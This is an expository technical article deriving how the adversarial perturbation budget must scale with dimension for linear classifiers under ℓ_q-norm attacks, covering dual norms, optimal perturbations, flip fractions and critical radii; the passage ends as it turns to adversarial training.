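# How the adversarial perturbation budget must scale with dimension: the critical radius of linear classifiers under ℓ_q attacks

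## Linear classifiers, norm-bounded attacks and growing dimension

An adversarial attack on a classifier is a small, deliberate change to an input that alters the classifier's prediction. In the best-known cases, a change too faint for a person to notice can make a neural network mislabel an image. Linear classifiers, which decide by adding up weighted features, have the same weakness, and for them one can calculate exactly how often an attack succeeds. The success rate depends on how large a change the attacker may make and how many features the input has. A limit that is strict for ten features can be ineffective for ten thousand, so studying attacks on high-dimensional data requires a rule for how the permitted change should vary with the number of features.

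### The classifier and the attacker

A linear classifier takes an input x, which is a list of d numbers called features, and gives it one of two labels, +1 or −1. It has one weight per feature, collected in a vector w. The score of an input is the weighted sum

⟨w,x⟩ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d,

and the prediction is the sign of the score. Inputs with a score of exactly zero form the decision boundary, which is a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3 and a flat surface of dimension d − 1 in general.

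The margin of an input is the absolute value of its score, |⟨w,x⟩|. To change the prediction, an attacker must move the score toward zero by at least the margin. Doubling every weight doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so a margin is meaningful only relative to how much the attacker can change the score.

The attacker knows w and x, picks a perturbation δ, and hands the classifier x + δ instead of x. The only constraint is on the size of δ, which may not exceed a number ε, the perturbation radius or budget. Size here means an ℓ_q norm, defined for any q ≥ 1 as

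‖δ‖_q = (|δ₁|^q + |δ₂|^q + … + |δ_d|^q)^(1/q).

The ℓ_1 norm of a perturbation is the sum of the absolute changes to all features, and the ℓ_2 norm is its Euclidean length. As q goes to infinity, the largest entry dominates the ℓ_q norm, so the ℓ_∞ norm is the largest absolute change to any single feature.

For example, a linear classifier with four weights, all equal to 1, gives the input x = (0.9, −0.2, 0.4, 0.3) a score of 1.4 and predicts +1. Under any of the three norms, an attacker with a budget of 1 can lower a single feature by 1, which reduces the score to 0.4 but doesn't change the prediction. The norms differ in how much change they allow when the attacker spreads it over all four features.

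| Attack norm | Change to each feature when a budget of 1 is spread evenly | Score after that attack | Budget that brings the score to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1 | 0.25 | 0.4 | 1.4 |
| ℓ_2 | 0.5 | −0.6 | 0.7 |
| ℓ_∞ | 1 | −2.6 | 0.35 |

Spreading the change across features does not help the ℓ_1 attacker, who fails either way. The ℓ_2 attacker succeeds only by spreading it, and the ℓ_∞ attacker succeeds by a wide margin. When the weights are equal, no attack within these budgets does better than an even spread. For other weights, the best attack follows from the dual norm of w. The gap between the changes each norm allows per feature widens quickly as features are added. With 10,000 features, spreading a budget of 1 evenly allows a change of 0.0001 per feature in ℓ_1, 0.01 in ℓ_2 and 1 in ℓ_∞.

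A perturbation budget is meaningless without a specified norm. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a monograph on deep learning theory, treats the choice of norm as an assumption about what the attacker can do. An ℓ_∞ limit models many tiny changes, while an ℓ_2 limit restricts the Euclidean length of the whole perturbation. Neither is a perfect model of what people perceive.

### Measuring the attacker's success

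The last column of the table is an instance of what Zhao calls the local robust radius: the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction on a given input. An input with a local robust radius above ε is safe from an attacker with budget ε. Over a whole population of inputs, the natural summary is the flip fraction, the probability that some allowed perturbation changes the prediction on a random input:

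flip fraction = P( some δ with ‖δ‖_q ≤ ε gives sign⟨w,x+δ⟩ ≠ sign⟨w,x⟩ ).

As ε increases from zero, the flip fraction rises from 0 to 1. It passes one half at the critical radius, which is the median of the local robust radius. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, use the flip fraction for classifiers in general and call it "adversarial vulnerability".

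The flip fraction makes no reference to the correct label. Most of the literature reports a quantity that does, the robust error, which is the probability that some allowed perturbation leaves the classifier with a wrong answer. At ε = 0 it equals the ordinary error rate. It can only increase from there, because an attacker who finds an input already on the wrong side can leave it alone. Tanner, Vilucchio and colleagues (2024), in *A High Dimensional Statistical Model for Adversarial Training*, accordingly split it in two:

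robust error = ordinary error + boundary error.

The boundary error is the probability that the classifier labels an input correctly before the attack but mislabels it under some allowed perturbation. It therefore excludes mistakes the classifier makes without an attack.

Suppose a classifier labels 900 of 1,000 inputs correctly, and an attacker with a certain budget can flip 300 of those 900 and 60 of the other 100. The ordinary error is 10%, the boundary error 30% and the robust error 40%. The flip fraction is 36% because it includes the 60 inputs that the attacker could turn from wrong to right but has no reason to change. The boundary error never exceeds the flip fraction, and the two are equal when the classifier makes no errors without an attack, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues point out for the loss of accuracy under attack.

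The flip fraction is the more convenient measure for finding how ε should depend on d, because it requires only the weights and the distribution of inputs, with no assumption about where the labels come from. But a user of the classifier would care about robust error. Neither measure accounts for the possibility that a large enough perturbation also changes the correct answer.

Robust error is also called "robust risk" or "adversarial test error", and some papers report robust accuracy, which is one minus the robust error.

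### Why theorists let the dimension grow

Real inputs have many features. Even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072. We cannot derive exact formulas for a classifier trained on such data at any particular d, because the trained weights depend in a complicated way on every random training example. In the limit of large d, much of this randomness averages out, and a few summary numbers determine the error.

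When the classifier has to learn its weights, the number of training examples n matters as well. If n grew while d stayed fixed, the effects of scarce data would vanish from the theory, so the usual choice is the proportional limit, in which n and d both go to infinity while the ratio n/d stays fixed. In *Precise Statistical Analysis of Classification Accuracies for Adversarial Training*, Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi (2020) study data from two Gaussian clouds, one per label, and prove that there is a threshold in n/d. With probability tending to one, some linear classifier gets every training example right even under attack if n/d is below the threshold, and none does if it is above.

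The formulas are derived for an infinite number of features, but they are already accurate with a few hundred. Taheri, Pedarsani and Thrampoulidis (2020), in *Asymptotic Behavior of Adversarial Training in Binary Classification*, compared their predictions with classifiers trained on 200 features, averaged over 20 runs, and found close agreement. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2026), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, report good agreement at d = 500. Both comparisons use synthetic data drawn from the theory's model, so they show that the limit approximates the finite model well but provide little evidence about how well the model describes real data.

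Large d is also of interest because researchers disagree about its effect on robustness. *Overparameterized Linear Regression under Adversarial Attacks* (Ribeiro and Schön, 2022) describes one line of research that attributes vulnerability to high dimension and another that finds larger models can be more robust. The paper studies regression, where the output is a number instead of a label, and in one of its set-ups both views hold, depending on the attack. Adding features made the model steadily more vulnerable to ℓ_∞ attacks. Against ℓ_2 attacks, adding features made it more robust once it had more features than training examples.

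Results like these depend on how the budget ε changes as the dimension d grows. For inputs of fixed typical length, classifiers with random weights and any q > 1, Vilucchio and colleagues show that the probability of a successful attack tends to one if ε stays fixed. They prove this for an attacker who must also leave the true scoring rule's value unchanged, so it also holds for an unrestricted attacker. This limit cannot be used to compare classifiers, because the robust error is 100% for good and bad ones alike, whatever the training method. If ε instead shrinks too quickly with d, the flip fraction goes to zero and the robust error falls back to the ordinary error.

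The question is how fast ε must change with d to keep the flip fraction strictly between 0 and 1 as d goes to infinity. Papers in this field tend to answer it in a line or two among their assumptions. Taheri and colleagues, for example, include a factor that depends on d in their ℓ_∞ budget and describe it as the normalisation needed for "non-trivial results". The scalings differ between papers, sometimes for substantive reasons and sometimes only because researchers measure their inputs on different scales.

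### Two scales for the input

Theorists use two conventions for scaling features. Under the unit-variance convention, each feature has variance 1, so a typical input has Euclidean length about √d. Under the unit-length convention, each feature has variance 1/d, so a typical input has length about 1 in any dimension, and individual features shrink as d grows.

To pass from unit variance to unit length, divide every input by √d. The attack has to shrink by the same factor to remain the same attack, since (x + δ)/√d has the same predicted label as x + δ. Dividing δ by √d divides every one of its ℓ_q norms by √d, so the conversion does not depend on q:

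ε (unit variance) = √d × ε (unit length).

With 10,000 features the two radii for one and the same attack differ by a factor of 100.

Overlooking this factor can reverse a conclusion. With independent Gaussian features and ε = 0.1, an ℓ_2 attacker can flip about 8% of predictions at every d under the unit-variance convention. Under the unit-length convention, the attacker can flip 68% of predictions at d = 100 and practically all of them at d = 10,000. This increase occurs because the attack grows tenfold relative to a single feature. Someone who saw only the unit-length results might wrongly conclude that high dimension makes linear classifiers fragile against ℓ_2 attacks.

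Taheri and colleagues keep the feature variances between fixed constants, which amounts to the unit-variance convention. Their ℓ_∞ budget shrinks in proportion to 1/√d, and their ℓ_2 budget does not depend on d. Sabelli (2026), in *Homogenization of $\ell_2$-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions*, also keeps the variances bounded and the ℓ_2 radius constant as d grows. Vilucchio and colleagues use the unit-length convention, and their ℓ_2 radius shrinks in proportion to 1/√d. This difference in ℓ_2 scaling comes entirely from the factor of √d between the two conventions.

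Tanner and colleagues keep the size of the features independent of d and put the 1/√d in the score, as ⟨w,x⟩/√d. This factor shrinks the margin and the attacker's effect on the score equally, so it cancels. The radius in their formulas is therefore already a unit-variance radius and needs no conversion, though the notation could suggest otherwise. The variance of the features determines the convention, regardless of where else a √d appears.

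Javanmard and Soltanolkotabi model the two classes as Gaussian clouds centred at μ and −μ. They set the budget to a constant times ‖μ‖_q, using the same norm that bounds the attack, rather than to an explicit power of d. They reason that an attacker who could move inputs by 2μ could shift one cloud onto the other, and no classifier could then do better than guess. The budget still depends on d through ‖μ‖_q. If μ has Euclidean length of order 1 and entries of comparable size, its ℓ_∞ norm is of order 1/√d and its ℓ_2 norm is of order 1. Taheri and colleagues use the same factors but reach them by a different argument.

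Whether the budget grows or shrinks with the dimension d therefore depends on how the data are scaled as well as on the attack. Suppose the weights are dense, meaning that their entries are all of comparable size. The informative ℓ_2 radius is then constant under the unit-variance convention and shrinks under the unit-length convention. The informative ℓ_∞ radius shrinks under both, and faster under the unit-length convention. For q between 1 and 2, the radius must grow with d under the unit-variance convention and shrink under the unit-length convention.

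## How the dual norm turns a budget into a change of score

A perturbation δ changes the score from ⟨w,x⟩ to ⟨w,x⟩ + ⟨w,δ⟩. The second term does not depend on the input, so an attacker can shift every score by the same amount. The largest value that ⟨w,δ⟩ can take within the budget determines which predictions are at risk.

### The dual norm

Whatever norm limits the perturbation, the dual norm of w is the largest change in the score that a perturbation of size 1 can cause:

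‖w‖_* = max { ⟨w,δ⟩ : ‖δ‖ ≤ 1 }.

With a budget of ε, the attacker can multiply that perturbation by ε, so the largest change in the score, called the shift, is ε‖w‖_*. The attacker can push the score equally far up or down, because −δ has the same size as δ.

Dohmatob and Scetbon (2023), in *Robust Linear Regression*, use this definition for attacks in an arbitrary norm. In regression the attacker wants to increase the gap between the prediction and the true value, and the worst attack widens every such gap by exactly ε‖w‖_*. If a model has mean squared error E on their Gaussian data, the attack raises it to

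E + 2√(2/π) ε‖w‖_* √E + ε²‖w‖_*².

The attack norm enters this formula only through ‖w‖_*.

For ℓ_q attacks the dual norm has a simple form. It is the ℓ_{q*} norm, where 1/q + 1/q* = 1. The dual of ℓ_1 is ℓ_∞, the dual of ℓ_∞ is ℓ_1, and ℓ_2 is its own dual. In between, q = 4 goes with q* = 4/3. The proof rests on Hölder's inequality:

|⟨w,δ⟩| ≤ ‖w‖_{q*} ‖δ‖_q.

For q strictly between 1 and ∞, start from Young's inequality, which holds for any two non-negative numbers a and b:

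ab ≤ a^{q*}/q* + b^q/q, with equality exactly when a^{q*} = b^q.

Suppose first that ‖w‖_{q*} = 1 and ‖δ‖_q = 1. Setting a = |w_i| and b = |δ_i| and adding up over all features gives

Σ|w_i δ_i| ≤ (1/q*) Σ|w_i|^{q*} + (1/q) Σ|δ_i|^q = 1/q* + 1/q = 1.

Since |⟨w,δ⟩| is at most the sum on the left, this gives Hölder's inequality for vectors of norm 1. Rescaling w or δ multiplies both sides by the same factor, so the inequality holds for all vectors. The case q = ∞ follows directly, because no feature changes by more than ‖δ‖_∞ and so the score changes by at most ‖δ‖_∞ Σ|w_i|. The same reasoning with w and δ swapped covers q = 1.

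By Hölder's inequality, the shift is at most ε‖w‖_{q*}. To show that the attacker can achieve this bound, we need a perturbation that makes the inequality an equality.

### The best perturbation

Equality requires that all the products w_i δ_i have the same sign, so that nothing cancels, and that |δ_i|^q is proportional to |w_i|^{q*}. Write s for the sign of the score, which the attacker wants to reverse. The perturbation that meets both conditions and uses the whole budget is

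δ_i = −s ε sign(w_i) (|w_i| / ‖w‖_{q*})^{q*−1}.

Since (q* − 1)q = q*, the q-th powers of the absolute values of the perturbation's entries add up to ε^q, so its ℓ_q norm is ε. Multiplying each entry by w_i and summing gives a score change of −sε‖w‖_{q*}, as required.

The exponent q* − 1 controls how strongly the attacker favours features with large weights. For q = 2 it equals 1, so the perturbation is parallel to w. For q = ∞ it equals 0, and every feature with a non-zero weight changes by the full ε, in a direction that depends only on the sign of the weight. As q falls toward 1, the exponent goes to infinity and the attacker concentrates the change on the features with the largest weights. At q = 1, the best attack puts the whole budget on the feature with the largest absolute weight. If several features tie for largest, the attacker can divide the budget among them in any way, which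 is why spreading the change made no difference in the ℓ_1 attack when all four weights were equal.

The input affects this perturbation only through the sign s, so the same perturbation is the best attack on every input that the classifier labels +1, and its negative is the best attack on every input labelled −1. For a neural network, the best direction varies from input to input. Zhao obtains an approximate attack by replacing w with the gradient of the loss, which for q = ∞ gives the fast gradient sign method. This approximation is good only for small changes, whereas the formula for a linear classifier is exact at any ε.

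### When an attack can succeed

A perturbation that brings the score to zero exists if and only if

ε‖w‖_{q*} ≥ |⟨w,x⟩|.

If the inequality holds, the perturbation above, scaled down if necessary, reaches the decision boundary. If it does not hold, no perturbation within the budget can reach the boundary, by Hölder's inequality. Vilucchio and colleagues state the same condition for an unrestricted attacker, and replace ‖w‖_{q*} with a smaller quantity when the attacker must leave the true scoring rule's value unchanged. With exact equality, the attacker reaches the boundary without crossing it, but this has probability zero when inputs have a continuous distribution, so it does not affect the flip fraction.

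The classifier labels x correctly under every allowed attack when y⟨w,x⟩ > ε‖w‖_{q*}, where y is the true label, +1 or −1. Checking this takes one pass through the weights.

Solving for ε gives the smallest budget that suffices, which is the distance from x to the decision boundary measured in the ℓ_q norm:

distance = |⟨w,x⟩| / ‖w‖_{q*}.

This is the local robust radius of a linear classifier. Rescaling all the weights leaves it unchanged. If the classifier also adds a constant b to its score, the numerator becomes |⟨w,x⟩ + b| and the denominator doesn't change.

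*Robustness of classifiers to uniform $\ell_p$ and Gaussian noise* (Franceschi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018) proves the formula geometrically, by growing a ball around x until it touches the boundary. The ℓ_∞ ball is a cube, and a corner touches first. Moving from the centre to a corner changes every feature by the same amount. The ℓ_1 ball has its corners on the coordinate axes, so reaching the first point of contact changes only one feature.

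### An example with four weights

Take w = (4, −2, 2, 1) and x = (0.6, 0.5, −0.1, 0.6). The score is 2.4 − 1.0 − 0.2 + 0.6 = 1.8, so the classifier predicts +1 and the attacker has to lower the score by 1.8.

| Attack norm | Dual norm of w | Distance to the boundary | Smallest perturbation that reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_1 | 4 | 0.45 | (−0.45, 0, 0, 0) |
| ℓ_2 | 5 | 0.36 | (−0.288, 0.144, −0.144, −0.072) |
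| ℓ_4 | 6.60 | 0.27 | (−0.231, 0.183, −0.183, −0.145) |
| ℓ_∞ | 9 | 0.20 | (−0.2, 0.2, −0.2, −0.2) |

With a budget of 0.3, an attacker would succeed under ℓ_4 and ℓ_∞ but fail under ℓ_1 and ℓ_2. Matching the perturbation to the weights matters more under ℓ_1 than under ℓ_2. An attacker who changed all four features by equal amounts, in the right directions, would need an ℓ_2 budget of 0.40 instead of 0.36, but an ℓ_1 budget of 0.80 instead of 0.45.

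The distances fall from the top of the table to the bottom, but this doesn't make ℓ_∞ attacks more efficient in any absolute sense. The ℓ_∞ perturbation in the last row has a Euclidean length of 0.4, which is more than the ℓ_2 attacker needs. An ℓ_∞ ball of radius ε fits inside an ℓ_2 ball of radius ε√d, but fills a vanishing fraction of it as d grows. To compare the two norms fairly, Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, propose using balls of equal volume, which for large d means an ℓ_2 radius of about 0.48 ε√d. They argue that the better choice of norm still depends on the application.

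### Random noise of the same size

Random changes are much less effective than chosen ones. Suppose that a coin toss for each feature decides whether it goes up or down by ε. This noise has the same ℓ_∞ norm as the best attack. It changes the score by

ε(±w₁ ± w₂ ± … ± w_d),

which is zero on average and has standard deviation ε‖w‖_2, since the variances of independent terms add up. The attacker picks the signs so that all the terms push the same way, and gets ε‖w‖_1.

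The attacker's advantage is therefore about ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2. In the four-weight example this is only 9/5 = 1.8, yet with a budget of 0.2, just one of the sixteen possible sign patterns reaches the boundary. For d equal weights the ratio is √d. If the weights are independent draws from a Gaussian distribution with mean zero, the average absolute weight is √(2/π), or about 0.8, times the standard deviation, so the ratio is about 0.8√d. With 10,000 such weights, the attacker moves the score about 80 times as far as typical noise does.

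For ℓ_2, the fair comparison is with a perturbation of length ε in a uniformly random direction. Only its component along w affects the score. On average, the squared length of the noise is spread evenly over d perpendicular directions, so this component is typically about ε/√d. The noise therefore changes the score by about ε‖w‖_2/√d, while the attacker can change it by ε‖w‖_2, which is about √d times as much for every choice of weights.

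Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard turned this into a theorem about distances. For each input they consider the largest radius at which random ℓ_2 noise flips the prediction with probability at most α, and they average this radius over all inputs. They compare it with the average distance to the boundary, which is what an attacker needs. For any α below 1/12, the ratio of the two lies between

√d / √(2 ln(2/α)) and √d / √(1 − 12α).

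At α = 1% the bounds are 0.31√d and 1.07√d. The proof uses the fraction of a sphere's surface that lies beyond a flat boundary. This fraction shrinks rapidly once the boundary's distance from the centre exceeds about 1/√d of the radius. For large d the component of the noise along w is nearly Gaussian, so the ratio is about 0.43√d at α = 1%.

Their experiments fit that value well. Fawzi and colleagues trained a linear support vector machine to separate handwritten fours from fives, with every image scaled to Euclidean length 1. The average distance to the boundary was 0.08, while random noise had to reach a length of 0.97 to flip 1% of predictions. The ratio is about 12, and 0.43√d is also 12 for images of 784 pixels. On colour photographs of aeroplanes and cars, with 3,072 features, the two lengths were 0.04 and 0.94, so the noise was nearly as long as the image itself. The ratio there is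 23.5, and the Gaussian approximation gives 24.

For other norms the gap depends on the weights. Franceschi and colleagues draw noise uniformly from the ℓ_q ball and show that the ratio is

d^{1/q} ‖w‖_{q*} / ‖w‖_2,

up to constants that depend only on how many flips one tolerates. The factor d^{1/q} appears because a typical entry of such noise is about ε/d^{1/q}. For weights pointing in a random direction, the expression grows like √d for every q above 1, with a constant of 1 at q = 2 and about 0.8 at q = ∞. At q = 1 it grows like √(2d ln d), which is faster by a factor of about 4 at d = 10,000. The gap can also disappear. A classifier that uses a single feature is no more vulnerable to an ℓ_∞ attacker than to coin tosses of the same size, apart from the half of the tosses that go the wrong way.

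Franceschi and colleagues tested the random-direction formula on trained weights, which do not point in a random direction. Their linear classifier separated the digits 0–4 from 5–9 with 84% accuracy. After they fitted one constant, the formula closely matched the noise level that flipped 1.5% of predictions, across all the norms they tried. The same constant worked for VGG-19, a deep image-recognition network.

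### Stable under noise, open to attack

A classifier can therefore pass a demanding test with random noise and still be easy to attack. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, call this the "paradox of apparent stability". They consider an input at Euclidean distance ρ from a flat boundary and add noise drawn uniformly from a ball of radius r, where r is at least ρ. The probability that the noise flips the prediction is at most

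½ (1 − ρ²/r²)^{d/2}.

With 3,072 features and noise up to ten times as long as the smallest successful attack, the bound is about one in ten million. The number of random samples needed to find a successful attack grows exponentially with d.

This exponential decline is compatible with the √d gap because it assumes that r/ρ stays fixed as d grows. If r instead grows to ρ√d, the bound settles near 0.3 and noise flips a substantial share of predictions. Sutton and colleagues caution that noise with a fixed ℓ_∞ norm grows this way, because its Euclidean length is proportional to √d. They also construct a case in which the typical distance to the boundary shrinks toward zero as d increases, and random noise remains effective in any dimension. The same happens with independent Gaussian features. Under the unit-length convention, the typical distance is about 1/√d, and random noise as long as the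 input flips about a quarter of predictions however large d is.

Sutton and colleagues also trained a separate neural network for each of several pairs of image classes. In the median pair, small attacks succeeded on 90% of test images. The researchers then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. When the perturbations were up to twice the length of the successful attack, at least one caused a misclassification for 0.17% of the images. This rose to 2.6% at five times the length and 41% at ten times.

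The last figure is far above what a flat boundary would allow. Even with 2,000 attempts per image, the bound permits noise ten times the attack's length to flip only about one image in 5,000. The networks' boundaries may curve toward the images, or the attacks, which searched along a single direction for each image, may have overestimated the distance. These networks do tolerate longer random noise than adversarial perturbations, but the linear formula overstates the gap. Adding random noise during training left the networks about as easy to attack and considerably reduced their accuracy.

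## Deriving the critical radius

An attacker flips a prediction when the shift, ε‖w‖_{q*}, is at least as large as the margin, |⟨w,x⟩|. The shift is the same for every input while the margin varies, so the flip fraction is the share of inputs whose margin is no larger than the shift. To find how ε must depend on d, we need to know how the typical margin and the dual norm ‖w‖_{q*} scale with d.

### The flip fraction for Gaussian inputs

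Suppose the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero and covariance matrix Σ, which lists the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. The score is a weighted sum of jointly Gaussian features, so it is also Gaussian, with mean zero and standard deviation √(wᵀΣw), where wᵀΣw is the sum of w_i w_j Cov(x_i, x_j) over all i and j.

Dividing the score by its standard deviation gives a standard Gaussian variable Z. The attack succeeds when |Z| ≤ t, where

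t = ε‖w‖_{q*} / √(wᵀΣw)

is the shift in standard deviations of the score. If Φ(t) denotes the probability that Z is at most t, then |Z| ≤ t has probability Φ(t) − Φ(−t) = 2Φ(t) − 1, and therefore

flip fraction = 2Φ( ε‖w‖_{q*} / √(wᵀΣw) ) − 1.

This holds exactly for every d. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro prove the corresponding formula for label-preserving attacks, which do not change the value of the true scoring rule.

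The flip fraction equals one half when Φ(t) = 3/4, which means t = 0.674. Solving for ε gives

critical radius = 0.674 √(wᵀΣw) / ‖w‖_{q*}.

Choosing a different percentage of predictions to flip changes only the constant factor in the critical radius. To flip 10% of predictions, the attacker needs a shift of 0.126 standard deviations, and to flip 90%, a shift of 1.645. Flipping 90% therefore takes a radius 13 times as large as flipping 10%, whatever the dimension, the weights or the norm.

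For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the standard deviation of the score is ‖w‖_2, so the critical radius is 0.674 ‖w‖_2/‖w‖_{q*}. Under the unit-length convention, the critical radius is smaller by a factor of √d. For an ℓ_2 attack, the two norms cancel, so the critical radius under the unit-variance convention is 0.674 for every d and every choice of weights. For any other attack norm, the critical radius depends on how the ratio of the two norms changes with d.

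Of the two assumptions behind this formula, the Gaussian one matters less. If the features are independent and the weights dense, the score is a sum of many small independent terms, so by the central limit theorem it is approximately Gaussian even when the features are not. Taheri and colleagues report simulations suggesting that their Gaussian results for trained classifiers carry over to sub-Gaussian features, whose extreme values are no more common than a Gaussian's.

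The assumption that scores centre on zero has more effect on the constant. If the inputs instead form two clouds, each with an average score two standard deviations from zero, the attacker needs a shift of about 2.0 standard deviations to flip half the predictions, three times as much as before. This multiplies the critical radius by a fixed factor but does not change how it scales with d, provided that the separation between the clouds, measured in standard deviations, does not change with d.

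### The dual norm of dense weights

If every weight has an absolute value between a and b, then each of the d terms in |w₁|^{q*} + … + |w_d|^{q*} lies between a^{q*} and b^{q*}. Taking the root gives

a d^{1/q*} ≤ ‖w‖_{q*} ≤ b d^{1/q*}.

So the dual norm of dense weights grows like d^{1/q*}. The same argument with exponent 2 shows that their Euclidean norm grows like √d. These two rates determine how the critical radius scales with d, but to get its constant we have to specify how the weights are distributed.

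Take the weights to be independent draws from a standard Gaussian distribution. Their overall scale is irrelevant, since it cancels in the ratio. For q > 1 the exponent q* is finite, and by the law of large numbers the average of the |w_i|^{q*} approaches its expected value:

(|w₁|^{q*} + … + |w_d|^{q*}) / d → E|Z|^{q*}.

Multiplying by d and taking the root of order q* gives

‖w‖_{q*} ≈ c d^{1/q*}, where c = (E|Z|^{q*})^{1/q*}.

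The expectation is a standard integral. Writing r for q*,

E|Z|^r = √(2/π) ∫₀^∞ z^r e^{−z²/2} dz,

and the substitution u = z²/2 turns this into 2^{r/2} Γ((r+1)/2)/√π, where Γ is the gamma function, an extension of the factorial to non-integers. Hence

c = √2 · ( Γ((q*+1)/2) / √π )^{1/q*}.

For an ℓ_∞ attack, q* = 1 and c = √(2/π) ≈ 0.798, the average absolute value of a standard Gaussian variable. For an ℓ_2 attack, c = 1. It rises to about 1.316 for q = 4/3, where q* = 4, because higher powers give more influence to the largest weights. As q approaches 1, c grows without bound, so the case q = 1 needs separate treatment.

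The approximation is good at moderate d. The ratio ‖w‖_1/‖w‖_2 typically varies by about 3% between random draws of 100 weights, and by about 0.3% between draws of 10,000. The critical ℓ_∞ radius varies by the same percentages.

Drawing the weights from another distribution changes c but not the exponent, as long as the expectation of |w_i|^{q*} is finite and positive. For example, c = 1 for every q if all weights have the same absolute value.

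### The critical rate

The standard deviation of the score is about √d for these weights under the unit-variance convention, and about 1 under the unit-length convention. Dividing by c d^{1/q*} and using 1/2 − 1/q* = 1/q − 1/2, we get

critical radius ≈ (0.674/c) d^{1/q − 1/2} (unit variance),

critical radius ≈ (0.674/c) d^{−1/q*} (unit length).

| Attack norm | c | Critical radius, unit variance | Value at d = 10,000 | Critical radius, unit length | Value at d = 10,000 |
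|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ_{4/3} | 1.316 | 0.51 d^{1/4} | 5.1 | 0.51 d^{−1/4} | 0.051 |
| ℓ_2 | 1 | 0.674 | 0.674 | 0.674 d^{−1/2} | 0.0067 |
| ℓ_4 | 0.870 | 0.78 d^{−1/4} | 0.078 | 0.78 d^{−3/4} | 0.00078 |
| ℓ_∞ | 0.798 | 0.845 d^{−1/2} | 0.0085 | 0.845 d^{−1} | 0.000085 |

We can check the ℓ_∞ entry with 10,000 standard Gaussian weights and features of variance 1. The score has a standard deviation of about 100, so half of inputs have a margin below 67.4. The weights' absolute values sum to about 7,980. Changing every feature by 0.0085 in the direction that reduces the margin therefore moves the score by about 68, enough to flip half the predictions.

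The exponent 1/q − 1/2 is positive for q below 2 and negative for q above 2, so the unit-variance radius grows with d in the first row and shrinks in the last two. The attacks are nearly the same size in all four rows, so these trends do not mean that high dimension protects a classifier against ℓ_{4/3} attacks or exposes it to ℓ_∞ attacks.

To see this, consider what the attacker has to do to a single feature. The attacker needs to move the score by about √d. There are d features, each with a weight of order 1, so it is enough to change each feature by about 1/√d. A vector with d entries of size 1/√d has an ℓ_q norm of

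(d · d^{−q/2})^{1/q} = d^{1/q − 1/2},

which is the critical rate. The amount of change per feature is of order 1/√d in every case, and the exponent 1/q − 1/2 only reflects how the ℓ_q norm adds up such changes. The Euclidean lengths of the attacks confirm this. At the critical radius, the best ℓ_{4/3} attack has a length of about 0.87, the ℓ_2 attack 0.67, the ℓ_4 attack 0.73 and the ℓ_∞ attack 0.85, for any large d. The input has a length of √d, which is 100 for 10,000 features.

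### The rescaled radius

Dividing ε by its critical rate gives the rescaled radius:

ε̃ = ε d^{1/q*} (unit length), or ε̃ = ε d^{1/2 − 1/q} (unit variance).

Both expressions give the same number for the same attack. For large d and Gaussian weights, the flip fraction is then

flip fraction ≈ 2Φ(c ε̃) − 1,

which no longer contains d. Holding ε̃ fixed as features are added keeps the flip fraction at a fixed value strictly between 0 and 1.

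Rescaled radii can be compared across dimensions but not exactly across norms, because c depends on q. At ε̃ = 1, an attacker flips 81% of predictions under ℓ_{4/3}, 68% under ℓ_2, 62% under ℓ_4 and 57% under ℓ_∞. The order is reversed when the unscaled ε is held fixed, because an ℓ_∞ attacker can then use every perturbation available to an ℓ_2 attacker, as well as others.

Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro trained classifiers and compared ℓ_2 and ℓ_∞ attacks using rescaled budgets. They found higher robust errors under ℓ_2 and concluded that the geometry of the attack matters beyond the difference in budgets. For Gaussian weights, however, the constants alone would produce this ordering, because an ℓ_∞ attacker needs a rescaled budget 25% larger to achieve the same shift. In that case, dividing the budget by c as well as by the power of d would remove the gap.

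The constant c also appears in the limiting robust error they report for trained classifiers, multiplied by the root-mean-square size of the weights. In that formula, the dual norm of the trained weights behaves like that of independent Gaussian draws. Their rule of thumb is that an ℓ_2 attack needs ε̃ of about 1 to flip half the labels. This is somewhat above the 0.674 derived here, but it refers to label-preserving attacks, which need a larger radius.

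### The radius as a share of the input

Another way to remove the dependence on units is to compare the attack with the input, using the same norm for both. Under the unit-variance convention the law of large numbers applies to the features just as it did to the weights. For finite q it gives ‖x‖_q ≈ c′ d^{1/q}, where c′ is the constant c with q in place of q*. The ratio is

critical radius / ‖x‖_q ≈ 0.674 / (c c′ √d).

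The powers of d that depend on q cancel, so the critical radius relative to the input's norm shrinks in proportion to 1/√d for every q strictly between 1 and ∞. This holds under both conventions, because changing the convention rescales the attack and the input by the same factor. The constant also varies little with q. It is 0.674 at q = 2 and 0.59 at both q = 4/3 and q = 4, which have the same constant because exchanging q and q* only swaps c and c′. With 10,000 features, an attacker can flip half of all predictions by changing the input by about 0.6% or 0.7% of its norm. With a million features, a tenth of that change is enough.

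The case q = ∞ has a small correction. The ℓ_∞ norm of the input is its largest feature, and the largest of d Gaussian features grows slowly with d, approximately as √(2 ln d). The ratio is therefore about

0.845 / √(2 d ln d).

At d = 10,000 the largest feature is typically about 4 standard deviations from zero, so the critical ℓ_∞ radius is 0.2% of that feature's magnitude. The logarithm appears only because the radius is measured relative to the largest feature. Relative to the standard deviation of a feature, the critical ℓ_∞ radius is proportional to 1/√d, with no logarithmic factor.

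The factor of 1/√d has the same origin as the attacker's advantage over random noise. A random input is no better aligned with the weights than noise is, so a well-aimed perturbation can cancel the input's score while being about √d times smaller than the input.

### From flipped predictions to robust error

So far the weights have been random, and the calculation has not used the correct labels. *On the Geometry of Regularization in Adversarial Training* (Vilucchio, Tsilivis and colleagues, 2024) connects the calculation to classifiers trained on data. It studies adversarial training, which fits the weights to training examples under attack, in the proportional limit with independent Gaussian features. A linear rule with its own weights generates the labels, possibly with noise.

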